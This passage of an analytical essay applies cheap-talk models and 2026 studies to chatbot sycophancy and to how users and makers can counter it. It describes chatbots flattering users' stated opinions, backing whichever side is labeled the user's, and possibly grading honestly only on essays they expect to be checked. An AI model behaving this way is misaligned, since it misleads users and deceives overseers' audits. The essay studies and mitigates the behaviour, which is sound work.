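The user could attribute her claim to somebody else, but the chatbot may still suspect that it is hers. Seo and colleagues found that whom a user attributes an opinion to matters a good deal on factual questions. In tests by Dubois and colleagues, changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped only slightly.

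Stored memory is harder to avoid, because the chatbot may already have her opinion from an earlier conversation. Partly hiding her opinion can give her less information than stating it. Suppose the chatbot infers her real view from her wording only 70% of the time, and flatters whichever view it infers. Its answer then gives her 0.12 bits of information, less than the 0.17 she would get by stating her view, because a "no" could now be flattery aimed at the wrong opinion.

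A user in a personal dispute can describe both parties without saying which one she is. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote 60 disputes, included both sides' accounts in every prompt and varied only which side was labeled as the user's. Changing the label shifted GPT-4.1's log-odds of backing a given side by an average of 9.3, enough to raise a probability of 1% to 99%. Telling the model not to be sycophantic made it lean against the user instead.

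Christian and Mazor then showed the model the verdict that a fresh copy of it had given when the parties were identified only by letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". This reduced the bias but didn't remove it: GPT-4.1 accepted the blind verdict 83% of the time when it favored the user and 76% of the time when it didn't. A user can avoid the remaining bias by asking the blind question in a new conversation and not taking the answer back to one that reveals which side is hers. She still has to describe the other party's case fairly.

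### Asking under both framings

A user who doubts she can hide her opinion can present opposite opinions in two new conversations. In one she says she thinks she can cancel for free, and in the other she says she thinks she can't. Suppose the chatbot judges the contract the same way both times, and flatters her in both conversations or in neither.

Half the time it agrees with both claims, and she learns nothing. The other half of the time it agrees with one claim and rejects the other, which reveals its judgment and is worth 0.53 bits. The pair is therefore worth

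$$(1-s) \times 0.53 \approx 0.27 \text{ bits}$$

compared with 0.17 from one question. If it agrees with both claims, she should ignore both answers and stay at even odds. If it agrees only with her own claim, she should be 90% sure, whereas a single "yes" would justify only 63%.

The result is the same if the chatbot decides separately in each conversation whether to flatter her. It always agrees with the claim that matches its judgment, so flattery affects only its answer to the other claim, which it accepts with probability $s$. The method does require the chatbot's judgment to stay the same between conversations. If the chatbot rejects both claims, its judgment has probably changed, or it is disagreeing for show.

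Sometimes the user only needs to ask about the opposite claim. Suppose she will cancel only if she is at least 80% sure that cancelling is free. If she says she thinks she can cancel for free, no reply can make her that sure. If she says she thinks she can't and the chatbot objects, she should be 90% sure that she can. She will hear this objection 45% of the time if cancelling is free and 5% of the time if it isn't. Sycophancy doesn't weaken disagreement as evidence, so she should word her question so that the chatbot has to disagree with her to give the answer that would change her decision.

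*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested four chatbots with paired framings. It took 1,000 conflicts from an online forum, each told once by the person the forum had cleared and once from the other party's perspective, and counted how often a chatbot cleared both. This share, which is the sycophancy rate in our model, was 43% for DeepSeek in the consumer app and 82.3% through the developer interface. These figures may overstate sycophancy, because a chatbot reluctant to blame anyone would also clear both sides, and retelling a story can change facts that matter. Christian and Mazor's disputes avoid the second problem because every prompt includes both accounts.

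A chatbot can also make the comparison itself. Bhalla and Gligorić had models consider both opposing assumptions before answering. This brought their measure of sycophancy close to zero, though with some overcorrection.

Memory can make the two-framing method misleading. If the chatbot remembers the user's real opinion and flatters it in both conversations, it will agree with her claim and reject the opposite, as an impartial chatbot would if it thought she was right. She would then be 90% sure of her claim, when the answers justified only 63% confidence.

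### Rankings instead of grades

Comparisons can be credible where grades aren't, because good news about one essay is bad news about another. We can work out how much a full ranking tells the user. Suppose she submits $n$ essays whose qualities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the chatbot has the same upward bias $b$ about each of them. She estimates the quality of the essay ranked $k$th from the bottom as $k/(n+1)$. These estimates add up to the same total in any order, so the bias gives the chatbot no reason to prefer one order to another. Her average squared error per essay is

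$$\frac{1}{6(n+1)}$$

With five essays, her expected squared error is 0.028, compared with 0.083 if she learned nothing. This is slightly below the 0.031 she would get from grades at $b = 0.1$, and it doesn't rise as $b$ grows. Ranking five essays therefore still helps her when the bias is above 1/4 and grades carry no information.

A chatbot that knows which essay is the user's may favor it, so she should remove the names and shuffle the order. If she adds essays whose quality she already knows to gauge how good hers is, its place among them would be no more credible than a grade, because a chatbot that recognised her essay could raise her estimate by ranking it higher. If all five essays are her own drafts, their qualities aren't independent, and they may all be poor, which a ranking can't reveal.

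The wording of a user's question also matters when she is choosing between two options. Parikh asked about each option in turn, so an adviser that always chose exactly one would say "yes" half the time. The models said "yes" 71% of the time to questions like "Should I go with Luna?", so they often approved both. They said "yes" 48% of the time when asked whether Luna was the better choice, and 31% when the question also named the alternative. A user who needs to choose should probably name both options and ask which is better, though Parikh tested only yes-or-no questions.

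### Consulting a second chatbot

*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that two biased advisers can sometimes reveal everything, even if neither would do so alone, when both are fully informed and the state has more than one dimension. Suppose one chatbot overrates arguments but is impartial about style, and another does the reverse. The user can ask the first only about style and the second only about the argument, and believe both. More generally, she lets each adviser move her estimates only in a direction where its interests match hers.

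This only works if the two chatbots' biases point in different directions. If both overrate argument and style equally, she can trust either chatbot on whether the essay's argument is better than its style, but not on whether the essay is good.

Chatbots probably share a bias toward the user's opinion, since training on similar ratings would push them in the same direction. The 106 models in Parikh's study came from more than twenty vendors, and nearly all agreed more after the user stated a preference.

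However, ratings may not be the main reason. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. Before training on preferences, when the models had only learned to predict text and imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Developers who use similar example answers could therefore produce similarly sycophantic models even if their raters differed.

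A second "yes" is much less informative when the chatbots share a bias. If two chatbots judge and flatter independently, two "yes" answers should raise our user's confidence from 50% to 75%. If they flatter on the same questions, her confidence should rise only to 64%, barely more than the 63% she should reach from one "yes".

But each chatbot is biased toward whatever opinion she states, so she can give the two chatbots opposite biases by telling one that she thinks she can cancel for free and the other that she thinks she can't. The table shows how many bits of information she gets if the chatbots judge independently but flatter her on the same questions.

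| What the user says she thinks | One chatbot | Two chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Her own view each time | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Opposite views | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.74 |

One neutral question is worth more than two answers from chatbots that know what she thinks.

### Choosing between competing answers

Hörner and Onuchic study two advisers who each want only to be picked by the user and have no stake in what she believes about the question. One knows the answer and the other knows nothing about it. The answer is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the user's own estimate is wrong by at most $e$. She sees both advisers' answers and tries to pick the informed adviser.

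If only one answer is within $e$ of her estimate, it must come from the informed adviser. If both are, they are equally credible. If she then chose by tossing a coin, the uninformed adviser would do best with a moderate answer, which is more likely to be close to her estimate. This is a form of pandering, and she can prevent it by favoring the more extreme answer when both are equally credible. If she favors it by the right amount, the uninformed adviser gains nothing by sounding moderate, and the informed one does best by telling the truth.

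In this equilibrium, she picks the informed adviser with probability

$$1 - \frac{e}{2} + \frac{e^2}{6}$$

which is 79% when $e = 0.5$. She also becomes certain of the answer 58% of the time. Hörner and Onuchic prove that she couldn't choose the informed adviser more often even if she committed to a rule in advance. She never has to choose an answer she finds less credible, because her preference for extreme answers applies only to ties.

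These results depend on several assumptions:

- exactly one adviser is better informed, and both advisers know which one it is;
- anything the other adviser knows is a less precise version of what the better-informed one knows;
- the judge has some information of her own;
- she must choose one of them, and each gains only from being chosen.

The second assumption fits poorly with two commercial chatbots that each make their own mistakes. Hörner and Onuchic acknowledge that their proof of truth-telling doesn't cover advisers with independent errors. The model also has less informative equilibria, including babbling.

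Pandering can return if, before reading the answers, the judge thinks one adviser is more likely to be informed. If that adviser is uninformed, it can rely on its reputation and give safe answers. This is a reason to hide the models' names from raters. An individual user can also favor the less expected of two equally credible answers without losing anything, but this affects the chatbots only if their makers train them on such choices.

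### Changing what the chatbot gains

A maker could reward the chatbot for accuracy that someone checks later, for example by comparing its mark for an essay with an editor's verdict. In the essay payoff, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the user feeling confirmed, suppose this adds a further weight $k$ on the accuracy of her estimate. The approval bias becomes

$$b = \frac{\lambda}{2(1-\lambda+k)}$$

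With $\lambda = 1/3$ and no later checks, $b$ is 0.25 and the chatbot's grades carry no information. Setting $k = 1$ lowers $b$ to 0.1, which allows two grades and cuts the user's expected squared error from 0.083 to 0.031. If the maker can check only a tenth of the essays, each check has to count ten times as much. This works only if the chatbot can't tell which essays the maker will check. Otherwise it can grade those honestly and flatter the user about the rest.

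The maker could instead raise the weight on the user's outcome. In the contract example, where $\lambda$ is the weight on her acting correctly, raising it from 0.45 to 0.55 would cross the threshold of one-half and make a useless chatbot fully informative. Raising it further would add no information. If the weight varies between conversations, raising it lowers $s$, because fewer conversations fall below one-half.

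Rewarding outcomes is less effective at making a chatbot honest on low-stakes questions, because the lower the stakes, the more weight outcomes need in the reward. A reward that counts every mistake equally doesn't have this problem, but it gives no extra weight to serious mistakes.

Although a penalty for misreporting doesn't change $b$, it can make reports more informative but also inflated. Bertomeu finds that this inflation can leave the sender worse off than under babbling, so a maker may not want to adopt such a penalty.

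If the chatbot learned to flatter by imitating examples, new incentives may change $s$ less than these calculations suggest. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should also change the data used in earlier training. Later training also mattered in some cases. One model's score for echoing users' opinions rose by 13.9 points between the imitation stage and the final version. The study's models had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may respond differently.

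Publishing the measured sycophancy rate doesn't directly change $b$, $\lambda$ or $s$, but it lets users discount the chatbot's answers correctly. The user in the earlier example must be 80% sure before acting, because a mistaken action loses her four times what a correct one gains. If she acts on every "yes" when $s = 0.5$, she loses 0.625 units per question on average. If she knows the rate, she ignores the "yes" and loses nothing. Asking about the opposite claim would gain her 0.125 units per question, and an impartial chatbot would gain her 0.25.

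Publication can also give the maker a reason to reduce $s$, but only to 1/7. At that rate, these users start to act on a "yes" but still gain nothing from asking.

The published rate also has to describe the chatbot people use. Klem and Peters found that consumer apps were generally more sycophantic than the same models accessed through developers' interfaces, although the reverse was true of DeepSeek's moral judgments. They cite a review of 113 studies, 96% of which relied mainly on developers' interfaces. The rate may also need to be reported separately for different prompt wordings, since *SyPS* (2026) measures how sycophancy changes between neutral prompts, requests for validation and instructions not to flatter. If the published rate is 0.1 but the true rate in the app is 0.5, our user will act on every "yes" and lose the same 0.625 units as if she knew nothing about sycophancy.
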